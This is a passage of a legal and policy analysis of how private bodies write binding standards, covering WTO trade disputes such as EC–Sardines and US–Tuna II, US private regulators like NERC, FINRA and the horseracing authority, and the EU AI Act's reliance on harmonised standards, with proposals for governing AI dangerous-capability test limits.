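Codex limits were only part of the argument in the hormone case, but a Codex standard was decisive in *EC–Sardines* in 2002. A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold in tins as "sardines". Peru cans a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. A 1978 Codex standard reserved the plain name for the European species but allowed 20 others to be sold under it with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". Peru argued that Europe had to allow such qualified names.

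Europe replied that its regulation was older than the WTO. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the duty to use international standards was continuing, so it covered existing laws as well as new ones. Europe also argued that a standard counted only if the international body had adopted it by consensus. The judges disagreed, because the ISO/IEC definition of a standard mentions consensus but the negotiators of the trade agreement had left it out of theirs, apparently on purpose.

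Europe then claimed that it had used the Codex standard, because its regulation matched the part about *Sardina pilchardus* and the rest concerned other fish. The Appellate Body compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16. A government must use all the parts of a standard that bear on its rule, and a rule that contradicts them is not based on the standard. The judges did not define how closely a rule must follow a standard when there is no contradiction.

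The panel had required Europe to prove that the Codex standard would not serve Europe's aims of clear labelling, consumer protection and fair competition. Europe won on this point at the Appellate Body, which instead required Peru to prove that the standard would be both effective and appropriate. Peru met this burden, as the panel had looked at dictionaries, national regulations and a letter from a British consumer group, and was not persuaded that most Europeans had always taken "sardines" to mean only the one species. In 2003 Europe changed its regulation to allow other species to be sold under the name "sardines" together with their scientific names.

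The officials who wrote the standard in 1978 could not have known it would decide a trade dispute 24 years later. But governments have some protection because the complaining country bears the burden of proof. Peru needed evidence of what shoppers understood by a word, which is fairly easy to get. It could be much harder to prove that an international standard is strict enough to meet another country's safety goals.

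### Which bodies count

The technical barriers agreement, unlike the food safety agreement, does not name its standards bodies, and this mattered in *US–Tuna II*. Mexican boats often caught tuna by putting their nets around dolphins, which swim above the fish. American law denied this tuna a "dolphin-safe" label, but a regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, allowed the label if observers saw no dolphin killed or badly injured. Mexico argued that the treaty's definition was an international standard, and a panel agreed.

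The Appellate Body overturned that finding in the WTO's *United States* (2012). An international standardising body must have "recognized activities in standardization", and its membership must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. New countries could join the dolphin programme only if the existing parties unanimously invited them. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but could not show that countries that asked to join were invited automatically. The United States still lost the case because its labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna.

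To decide what "open" meant, the judges used six principles that the WTO's committee on technical barriers had adopted in 2000:

- **Transparency:** the body publishes its plans and drafts early enough for people in all WTO countries to comment.
- **Openness:** membership is open without discrimination at every stage of the work, from setting policy to approving the text.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** every country's relevant bodies have a real chance to contribute, and the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
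- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standard meets regulatory and market needs and keeps up with science and technology.
- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies.
- **Development dimension:** the body helps developing countries overcome obstacles to taking part.

The panel in the sardine case treated these principles as only a statement of policy. In the tuna case, the WTO's Appellate Body gave them more weight, treating them as an agreement among all the members about what the treaty meant. A standards body that follows them will find it easier to show that its work is "recognized", and having developed a single standard can be enough.

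*Tuna* (2012), a post on an international economic law blog, points out that the WTO itself would fail this openness test, since countries can join only with the consensus of existing members. The post considers the test more demanding in many respects than the one for ordinary treaties. That seems reasonable, because a treaty binds only the countries that accept it, while an international standard can affect a country that voted against it.

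### Whose firms shape the standards

Formal openness does not give every country equal influence. The best-known evidence is in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2011). They surveyed more than 2,000 firms across several countries and industries and carried out over 200 interviews. They found that interests often conflicted, especially between Americans and Europeans, and that governments played little part in resolving these conflicts. European interests tended to prevail in product standards, which ISO and IEC write, and American interests in financial reporting.

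In *The New Global Rulers*, their full account of the research, Büthe and Mattli argue that economic power does not explain this pattern. Firms have influence when they learn of a proposal early and their country presents a single position. A German manufacturer can work through DIN, which follows ISO projects and represents Germany in them with one agreed position. The United States has hundreds of standards developers for products, so its firms may learn of proposals late and disagree among themselves. American institutions are more unified in finance.

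The explanation fits ISO's system of one member per country. However, the survey records firms' own accounts of their influence, and comparing drafts with final texts might give a different result. The research is also 15 years old, and China has since become far more active in both organisations. A more recent report, *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, lists "influence efforts" among the challenges that ISO and IEC face. American firms may have more influence over AI standards than the survey suggests, because ANSI runs the secretariat of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI.

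### Appeals into the void

These duties have become harder to enforce. As Hart and Murrill explain in a report for the US Congress, a panel first hears a dispute, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. Three of its members must hear each appeal. The United States accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members were left to hear an appeal. The last member's term ended a year later.

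A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges. The panel's report then never becomes binding, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. The EU, China, Japan and some other members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not. A dispute between the EU and China over a standard could therefore still end in a binding ruling, while the United States could block a ruling against itself. The EU has given itself the power to retaliate without WTO permission when an opponent blocks a case this way.

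The duties remain law. Governments still question one another's rules in the WTO's committees, and many would rather change a draft than spend years defending it. But the hormone case suggests that a government that cares strongly about a rule will keep it despite sanctions, and the threat of sanctions is now weaker.

### An ISO/IEC standard for AI evaluations

Suppose ISO and IEC published a standard for testing whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack. No country would have to make developers run the test. But a WTO member, such as the EU or China, might have to justify the difference if it already required a different test or planned to. The United States would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that state laws comply with Article 2.4. That article would not apply to purely voluntary guidance.

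A standard published quickly and with limited support might also qualify as an international standard, since the judges in the sardine case did not require consensus. A Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority, could therefore create duties for governments that opposed it. This is uncertain because the Appellate Body left open in the tuna case whether an international standard must meet further procedural conditions.

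A bigger uncertainty is whether the agreement covers AI models at all. It applies to products and the ways of making them, but not to services. A robot or medical scanner that contains AI is clearly a product. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's services treaty gives international standards much less weight. WTO members have never settled whether such software counts as a product or a service. Governments could therefore have the most freedom to choose their own tests for the frontier models that worry them most.

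Where the agreement does apply, a government could defend its departure from an international standard in several ways. National security is a legitimate objective, and it is also a listed reason for departing from international guidance on testing procedures. A government might argue that a published test of cyberattack skills is ineffective because developers can train their models to pass it, and that its own secret test is better. The complaining country would have to prove that the published test was good enough, probably without seeing the secret one. A government could also argue that the standard is ineffective because newer models have made it outdated. It would have more trouble defending a test that differed from the standard mainly in ways that suited its own companies.

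ISO and IEC would almost certainly qualify as international bodies. An American-led body could too, because the test is who may join, not where the body is based. ASTM accepts members from any country, and the United States has long maintained that organisations like it meet the six principles. The EU prefers bodies in which countries are represented, such as ISO. No WTO ruling has settled the disagreement.

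A body led by companies, like the one some AI developers are planning, would find it harder to qualify. It could be new, but it would have to admit the relevant bodies of every WTO member from the first draft onwards, and it could not give its founders a privileged say. If the founders chose who could join, it would fail for the same reason as the dolphin programme, and Article 2.4 would let other governments ignore its standards without explanation. A government that made those standards compulsory at home would also lose the presumption in Article 2.5.

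Even then, the body would not be entirely outside the trade rules. Du's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* analyses Article 4.1, which requires governments to take reasonable measures to make private standards bodies in their territory follow a code of good practice. The code requires these bodies to base their standards on international ones where they can. If ISO and IEC published first, the companies' body would be expected to start from their text.

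## Power grids and stockbrokers: private rule-writers under a public agency

The United States lets private bodies write binding rules for its power grid and its stockbrokers, subject to a public agency's approval.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio shut down after sagging into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had failed, so for over an hour its operators did not understand what was happening. The outage spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

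The industry already had voluntary rules for such a situation, published by the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Operators were supposed to return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a line, and to warn their neighbours. American and Canadian investigators concluded that FirstEnergy had done neither, but NERC could not fine anyone for ignoring its rules. The investigators' first recommendation was to make reliability standards compulsory.

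In 2005 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, to certify one organisation to write and enforce such standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. The next year it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, but ordered improvements to 56 of the 83.

### How a grid standard becomes binding

A drafting team, mostly engineers from the industry, writes a standard and posts it for comment before it goes to a ballot. During the cold weather project described below, voters belonged to ten groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. A standard passed if at least three-quarters of those who had signed up to vote took part and two-thirds of the weighted vote was in favour. Each group with enough voters counted equally, so packing one group, as the steel makers packed the fire association's meeting in 1980,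 would have had little effect on the other nine. But most of the groups represented companies that produce, carry or sell electricity, and together they could still defeat a rule that all of them found too expensive.

NERC's trustees, who must be independent of the industry, adopt the standard and file it with FERC. FERC approves it if it is fair and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, though not to its views on competition. If FERC is dissatisfied, it can send the standard back, or approve it and order changes. It can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject by a deadline, but it can't write one itself.

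This could lead to deadlock if FERC demands a rule and the industry votes it down. NERC's procedures let its trustees step in, as they did in August 2024 after voters rejected a draft on how solar and wind plants should cope with grid disturbances.

NERC and six regional bodies check compliance. Penalties can exceed $1.5 million a day for each violation. NERC must file each penalty with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 31 days unless FERC decides to review it. FERC can also investigate and penalise a company on its own. In 2019 a utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the utility's name for security reasons, so customers could not tell whether it was theirs.

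### Cold weather in Texas

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. After a similar freeze caused blackouts there in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC had recommended that plants prepare for winter, but NERC had issued only voluntary guidance.

After 2021 the binding standards arrived in stages:

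| Requirement | NERC filed it | FERC approved it | It took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants must have a cold weather plan | June 2021 | August 2021 | April 2023 |
| Plants must be able to run in extreme cold | October 2022 | February 2023 | Never, because the next version replaced it |
| The same, with narrower exceptions | February 2024 | June 2024 | October 2024 |
| The same, with outside checks on exceptions | April 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |

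Plants therefore had no binding duty to protect their equipment against extreme cold until 44 months after the storm. Another storm disabled plants across the eastern United States in December 2022, before even the planning requirement applied.

FERC's reviews account for little of the delay. Each took two to five months, much less than drafting, voting and the time allowed for installing equipment. The reviews also improved the text. The version filed in 2022 let a plant's owner avoid the work by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint, and FERC objected that owners could interpret this almost as they liked. The commission was satisfied only after two more versions. An agency able to edit the standard could have narrowed the exception itself in 2023.

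Texas's utility regulator wrote its own winter preparation rule and had it in force 16 months before NERC did. It adopted the rule in October 2021 and gave plants until December to comply. Its task was easier, though, because it was regulating one grid and could start with problems that plants had just experienced.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It dates from 2007, but its legal model comes from the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers, called self-regulatory organisations, regulate their members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most firms that trade securities for the public must join FINRA, so membership is in effect a licence. People who want a similar body for AI developers often cite FINRA.

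FINRA pays for its work mainly with fees from the firms it regulates. Its by-laws require more "public" governors than industry governors on its board, and member firms elect some of the industry governors. The board approves ordinary rules without a member vote and files them with the SEC, which invites public comment and must approve a rule if it is consistent with the securities laws. Fee changes and some minor rules take effect on filing, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, an editing power that FERC lacks.

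FINRA's staff can demand records and testimony from any member. If they bring charges, a FINRA hearing officer decides the case, usually with two panellists from the industry. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA. The firm or broker can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal appeals court. An appeal to the SEC normally suspends a fine until the SEC decides, but under FINRA's rules it does not suspend an expulsion.

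This saves taxpayers money and puts people who know the business in charge of routine supervision. But the public gets less information, because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and not FINRA.

### The coal cases

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President. Courts have inferred that the government cannot give either power to private parties without supervision, a limit called the private nondelegation doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) traces the doctrine through two coal cases.

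A 1935 law let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would be regulating. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices, and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's "authority and surveillance".

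The 2025 case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and hospitals. Telecommunications companies must pay a share of their revenue into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that share every quarter. It was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. A private company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the telecommunications companies' revenue forecasts, and the FCC uses these figures to calculate the share. An advocacy group, Consumers' Research, argued that the private company was in effect setting a tax.

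The Court rejected the challenge, 6–3. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, pointed out that the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC what an unclear rule means.

Consumers' Research replied that the FCC hardly ever changed the figures and was rubber-stamping them. Kagan answered that the frequency of changes did not matter, because the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company shared its projections informally before filing them, so any disagreements might have been aired before the filing. The nuclear regulator's engineers, who debate drafts on ASME's committees, have a similar chance to influence a text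 before their agency reviews it.

The group also objected to a rule under which the quarterly share is "deemed approved" after 14 days. Kagan replied that the FCC has already reviewed the projections and published the share by then, so the deadline only ends its last chance to revise the share. This reasoning gives less support to a law under which an agency's silence is the only approval. The automatic updates for infant products, which the agency can block only on safety grounds, come close to such a law.

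It is also unclear how long the doctrine will last in its present form. Justice Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether the private nondelegation doctrine is viable at all (Venable, *Enduring Delegations*, 2025).

### Who enforces the rules of horseracing?

In 2020 Congress copied much of the FINRA model for thoroughbred racing. It empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But it left out the agency's power to change the private body's rules, and the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law. When people objected to the racing authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the policy.

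The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the private racing authority had the final say over the rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all accepted that this fixed the problem with rule-writing.

The three circuits disagreed about enforcement. The racing authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and ask a court for an injunction. Anyone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then ask the FTC for review. The Supreme Court set aside all three rulings in June 2025 and told the circuits to reconsider in light of the telephone case. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have since done so, and each reached the same result as before.

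The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). Judge Sutton's opinion relied on the FTC's power to reconsider every penalty from scratch and to postpone it during that review. The FTC could also write rules limiting the racing authority's searches and subpoenas. Because the challengers had attacked the law as a whole rather than a particular use of it, they had to show that no enforcement under it could be constitutional. Sutton thought some enforcement plainly would be constitutional, such as penalizing a jockey filmed whipping a horse too much.

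The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions in June. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, argued that review at the end comes too late, because by then the racing authority has already searched, charged and fined people. He compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, where the enthusiasts would clearly be enforcing the law even if the mayor reviewed the fines. Penalties take effect at once unless a judge or the FTC suspends them. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten in his trailer, and the authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge affirmed the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

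Duncan also rejected the idea that the FTC could fix the problem by requiring its approval for searches or lawsuits, because Congress had given those powers to the racing authority and an agency can't rewrite a statute. His argument is strongest on injunctions, because the law gives the FTC no role in lawsuits seeking them. But according to the Sixth Circuit, the authority had never brought such a lawsuit. That makes it harder to justify striking down the whole enforcement system, including the penalties that the FTC can review.

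Both judges compared the racing authority with FINRA. Sutton noted that courts had repeatedly upheld the SEC's supervision of such bodies. Duncan replied that those courts had mostly considered rule-writing. He also listed powers that the SEC has over FINRA and the FTC lacks over the racing authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw its recognition. Duncan declined to say whether these powers make FINRA constitutional.

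NERC should be fairly safe under either approach. Unlike the agency in *Sunshine Anthracite*, which could rewrite a price, FERC cannot rewrite a grid standard. But no standard takes effect without FERC's approval, and FERC can refuse on policy grounds or order NERC to make a change. FERC can also enforce the standards itself and block a penalty before it applies.

The racing dispute may return to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and other challengers asked the justices in May to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, and the other side had until 28 August to respond, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). Mondaq's mid-year *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports that the law is still in effect and that the Eighth Circuit has yet to rule again.

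Another constitutional argument concerns who appoints the directors. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* contends that anyone with significant and continuing federal power is an officer of the United States, whatever their employer's legal form. The President, a court or the head of a department would then have to appoint them. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the federal government neither created the racing authority nor chooses its board. If courts accepted Cato's argument, a private regulator whose board chose its own members would be unconstitutional even if an agency supervised it closely.

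### Expelling a broker

Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* reports that FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage firm, of misappropriating more than $54.5 million from customers and tried to expel the firm. Alpine sued, arguing that a private body could not hold such power.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit gave Alpine a small part of what it wanted. FINRA could continue its case but could not expel the firm until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. The court treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, as a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website explains. Winning at the SEC a year later would not bring its customers back.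 The majority thought later SEC review was usually enough for other sanctions. Judge Walker, dissenting in part, would have gone much further against FINRA.

The ruling was preliminary. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes the resulting order as limited, stopping FINRA only from putting an expulsion into effect before the SEC has reviewed it. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the government had opposed the appeal without defending FINRA's structure, arguing only that the case was at too early a stage. The trial judge, Beryl Howell, later dismissed the whole complaint. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* quotes her finding that FINRA "is subordinate to the SEC".

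### A clause for AI test limits

The test that emerges from these cases is that a private body may help to make and apply federal rules if it is subordinate to an agency that can review and change its work. Suppose Congress passed this clause:

> The Model Testing Institute, a private body, shall set the highest score that an AI model may reach on each test of dangerous capabilities. Developers may not release a model that exceeds a limit. Each limit takes effect when the Institute publishes it. The Secretary of Commerce may cancel a limit that is inconsistent with this Act.

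It would probably fail. The limits bind developers before any official has agreed to them, and the Secretary's later review covers only whether they are consistent with the Act. The original racing law had the same flaw. If the Institute allowed models to complete 20% of the tasks in a cyberattack test and the Secretary thought anything above 10% was unsafe, the Secretary could not lower the limit. If AI developers ran the Institute, they would also be regulating their competitors, as in *Carter Coal*. The racing law reduces that problem by reserving five of the nine board seats for people from outside the industry and barring directors with a financial interest in the horses.

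A sounder version would change the last two sentences:

> The Institute shall propose each limit to the Secretary, and no limit takes effect until the Secretary approves it. The Secretary may reject or change a limit, before or after approving it, for any reason that serves the purposes of this Act.

Both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits should accept the rule-writing part of this. But a limit of 20% means little unless the test is fixed too. The Institute could replace easy tasks with hard ones, which would lower every model's score and let more dangerous models through without changing the limit. The Secretary would therefore have to approve both the test and the limit.

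Developers may train their models on old tasks, but approving every new one could be slow. In the telephone case, the FCC's contractor can produce new figures every quarter because the FCC has already fixed the rules for calculating them. The Secretary could similarly approve a method for replacing tasks with others of equal difficulty and let the Institute apply it. This would work only if the Institute could measure difficulty well enough to have little discretion in choosing tasks, and the Secretary would still need a chance to check the new test before it counted.

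The statute needs a separate clause on enforcement. An order to withdraw a model could ruin a small developer before any appeal, much as expulsion would have ruined Alpine, so the Institute should not be able to issue one alone. But waiting months for a review could be dangerous if the model really has the capability the test was meant to detect. It would be safer to let the Institute recommend an emergency order and the Secretary issue it. To satisfy the Fifth Circuit, the statute itself would also have to give the Secretary control over the Institute's investigations and lawsuits.

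These limits apply to federal law. A state that set up such an institute would have to check its own constitution, and the Sixth Circuit notes that state constitutions restrict private power in similar ways.

The Secretary would satisfy the Supreme Court's "say-so" test even by signing every proposal without reading it. To ensure real scrutiny, Congress would have to require the Secretary to publish reasons for accepting each limit, and fund staff who could rerun the Institute's tests.

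## The EU AI Act: standards and a code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, already relies on private standards. It puts most of its duties on companies that provide two kinds of AI. "High-risk" systems include software that sorts job applications and AI components that keep lifts safe. General-purpose models are the large models behind chatbots. The Act borrows its use of standards from product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. Earlier EU laws on digital technology, including the data protection rules of 2016, did not use product standards. General-purpose models can have harmonised standards too, but the Commission has not requested any, and companies follow a voluntary code of practice instead.

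### High-risk systems

The Act sets mostly general requirements for high-risk systems on subjects such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 40, a system that complies with a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal gets the usual presumption of conformity with the requirements that standard covers.

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a fallback if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that departs from the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be soon.

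Toymakers follow cited standards partly to avoid paying an outside assessor. Among the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, companies have the same reason only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers of hiring, credit-scoring or exam-marking software assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard. Their main benefit from following one is legal certainty. But since no outsider has to examine the software before it goes on sale, the standard may be the only detailed guide to how thoroughly a provider should test it.

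### The committee and its drafts

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. It replaced this request, M/593, with an amended version, M/613, in June 2025. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two bodies set up in 2021, drafts the standards. It has five working groups, including one for engineering and one for cybersecurity.

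The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, counts one finished standard. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | What the standard should cover | Stage in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | How a provider organises its work to comply with the Act | Published in July, cited in October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finding and reducing dangers to health, safety and rights | In development |
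| Data (prEN 18284) | Quality and handling of datasets | In development |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Measuring and managing bias | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Keeping records, informing users and letting people intervene | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | How often a system is right, and how well it copes with unusual inputs | In development |
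| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Resisting attacks on the system | In development |
| Conformity assessment | How to check a system against the Act | In development |

EN 18286 is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. A company can therefore earn the Act's first presumption of conformity without anyone testing its AI. The presumption covers only the Act's duty to have a quality management system, not the accuracy or fairness of the company's products.

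JTC 21 may adopt international standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI work. But the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had judged this standard unsuitable because its aim and its understanding of "risk" differed from the AI Act's. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as anything that could affect an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore still has more work to do in Europe.

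### How the standards fell behind

The first deadline for the standards was April 2025. That February, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. By April, CEN-CENELEC expected the work to continue into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

The amended request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides presented to the Council of the European Union. The high-risk rules were due to start the same month. Even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline, the Commission would still have had to check and cite the standards, and companies would have had no time to apply them before the rules started.

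In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, adopted measures to speed up the standards that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. The boards asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to be published directly after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

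Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. National bodies still vote at the enquiry stage, and the public can still comment. But the final vote normally lets national bodies reject a text after seeing how the committee has answered their comments. A small group also gives its members more influence, which matters more for drafts that were late because people disagreed than for drafts that only needed editing.

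The EU then postponed the high-risk rules themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying their starting date to the availability of standards and other guidance, with a final deadline. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, moves the start of the rules for listed uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and of those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. It lists the missing standards as one reason for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities.

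The postponement will last much longer for some systems. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore gives providers an extra 16 months to put hiring software on the market under this exemption.

The missed April 2025 deadline arguably met one of the conditions for common specifications, but the Commission did not write any. It told the Ombudsman that it valued the consensus of industry and society, had no plans for common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This fallback puts little pressure on the standards bodies because the Commission hesitates to use it.

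The new dates leave some room for further delay. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after it was published. If the remaining standards came out by the spring of 2027 and the Commission cited them as quickly, companies would have a few months to adapt before December. Delivering the standards much later would repeat the problem of 2026.

### What an accuracy standard leaves open

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The draft standard prEN 18229-2 should help companies turn this requirement into a test.

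Imagine three programs that each screen the same 1,000 job applicants, of whom 100 could do the job well:

| Program | Suitable people rejected | Unsuitable people shortlisted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Cautious | 45 | 5 | 95% |
| Generous | 20 | 70 | 91% |

The useless program is right 90% of the time. The cautious one scores highest and suits an employer who wants to hold few interviews. But the generous one rejects fewer than half as many suitable people, so applicants would probably prefer it. An engineer can measure all of this, but deciding which errors matter most means weighing the employer's time against the applicants' chances. Breaking the errors down by sex or age might change the choice again.

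Robustness raises similar questions. The tester has to decide how unusual a CV's layout can be before the program may reasonably misread it.

A standard that covers hiring, exam marking and lifts can hardly set one pass mark for all of them, but it can tell providers to choose a suitable measure, test the system on relevant data and justify the result. The draft standard on risk management takes this approach. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, so the committee does not set the limit. The toy standard sets one limit for every manufacturer.

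This is hard to reconcile with the checklist the Commission uses to review drafts. Under the checklist, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. Requirements for the product are also preferred to requirements for the company. Standards for narrower uses could come closer to meeting these criteria. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission is to request further standards for AI in regulated products, and a committee working on only one kind of medical device would find it easier to agree on an error rate.

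In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, published in 2021 when the Act was still a proposal, the law professors Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised its reliance on standards. They argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights, and that committees would be making value judgements that belonged in politics. The hiring example supports their view that technical choices contain value judgements. But if the standard leaves the pass mark open, the company selling the software, rather than a committee, decides how many suitable applicants the software may wrongly reject.

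### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, found that 55% of 143 committee members represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission points to a March 2025 questionnaire, run by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

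Both figures could be right. The task group relied on what experts said about themselves, and some of those it counted as independent may be consultants whom the Observatory counted as business. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

The number of participants is also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness task group, while the environmental group ECOS mostly observes. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 for their work on standards in all fields.

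ETUC also coordinates a public newsletter about the committee's work, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. The twelfth edition of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) came out that December. The task group reviews each issue, but the newsletter carries a disclaimer that it does not give the official position of the bodies it covers. CEN and CENELEC cite the newsletter, along with a website and a LinkedIn group, as evidence that they have gone further than usual to inform the public. Still, under their rules, working documents should not leave the participating organisations, and their code of conduct restricts members from revealing who said what.

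In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the Observatory that it "is not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce. That July, the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients and ensure a better balance of interests. It based its complaint on the Court of Justice's rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public must be able to read them.

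In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted more responsibility, saying it had a duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the results. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts but do not write the standards. The Commission will use its own staff for the final review instead of outside consultants, which is close to what ANEC has asked for in general.

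The Commission conceded little on transparency. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the Court's ruling on access does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, arguing that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs.

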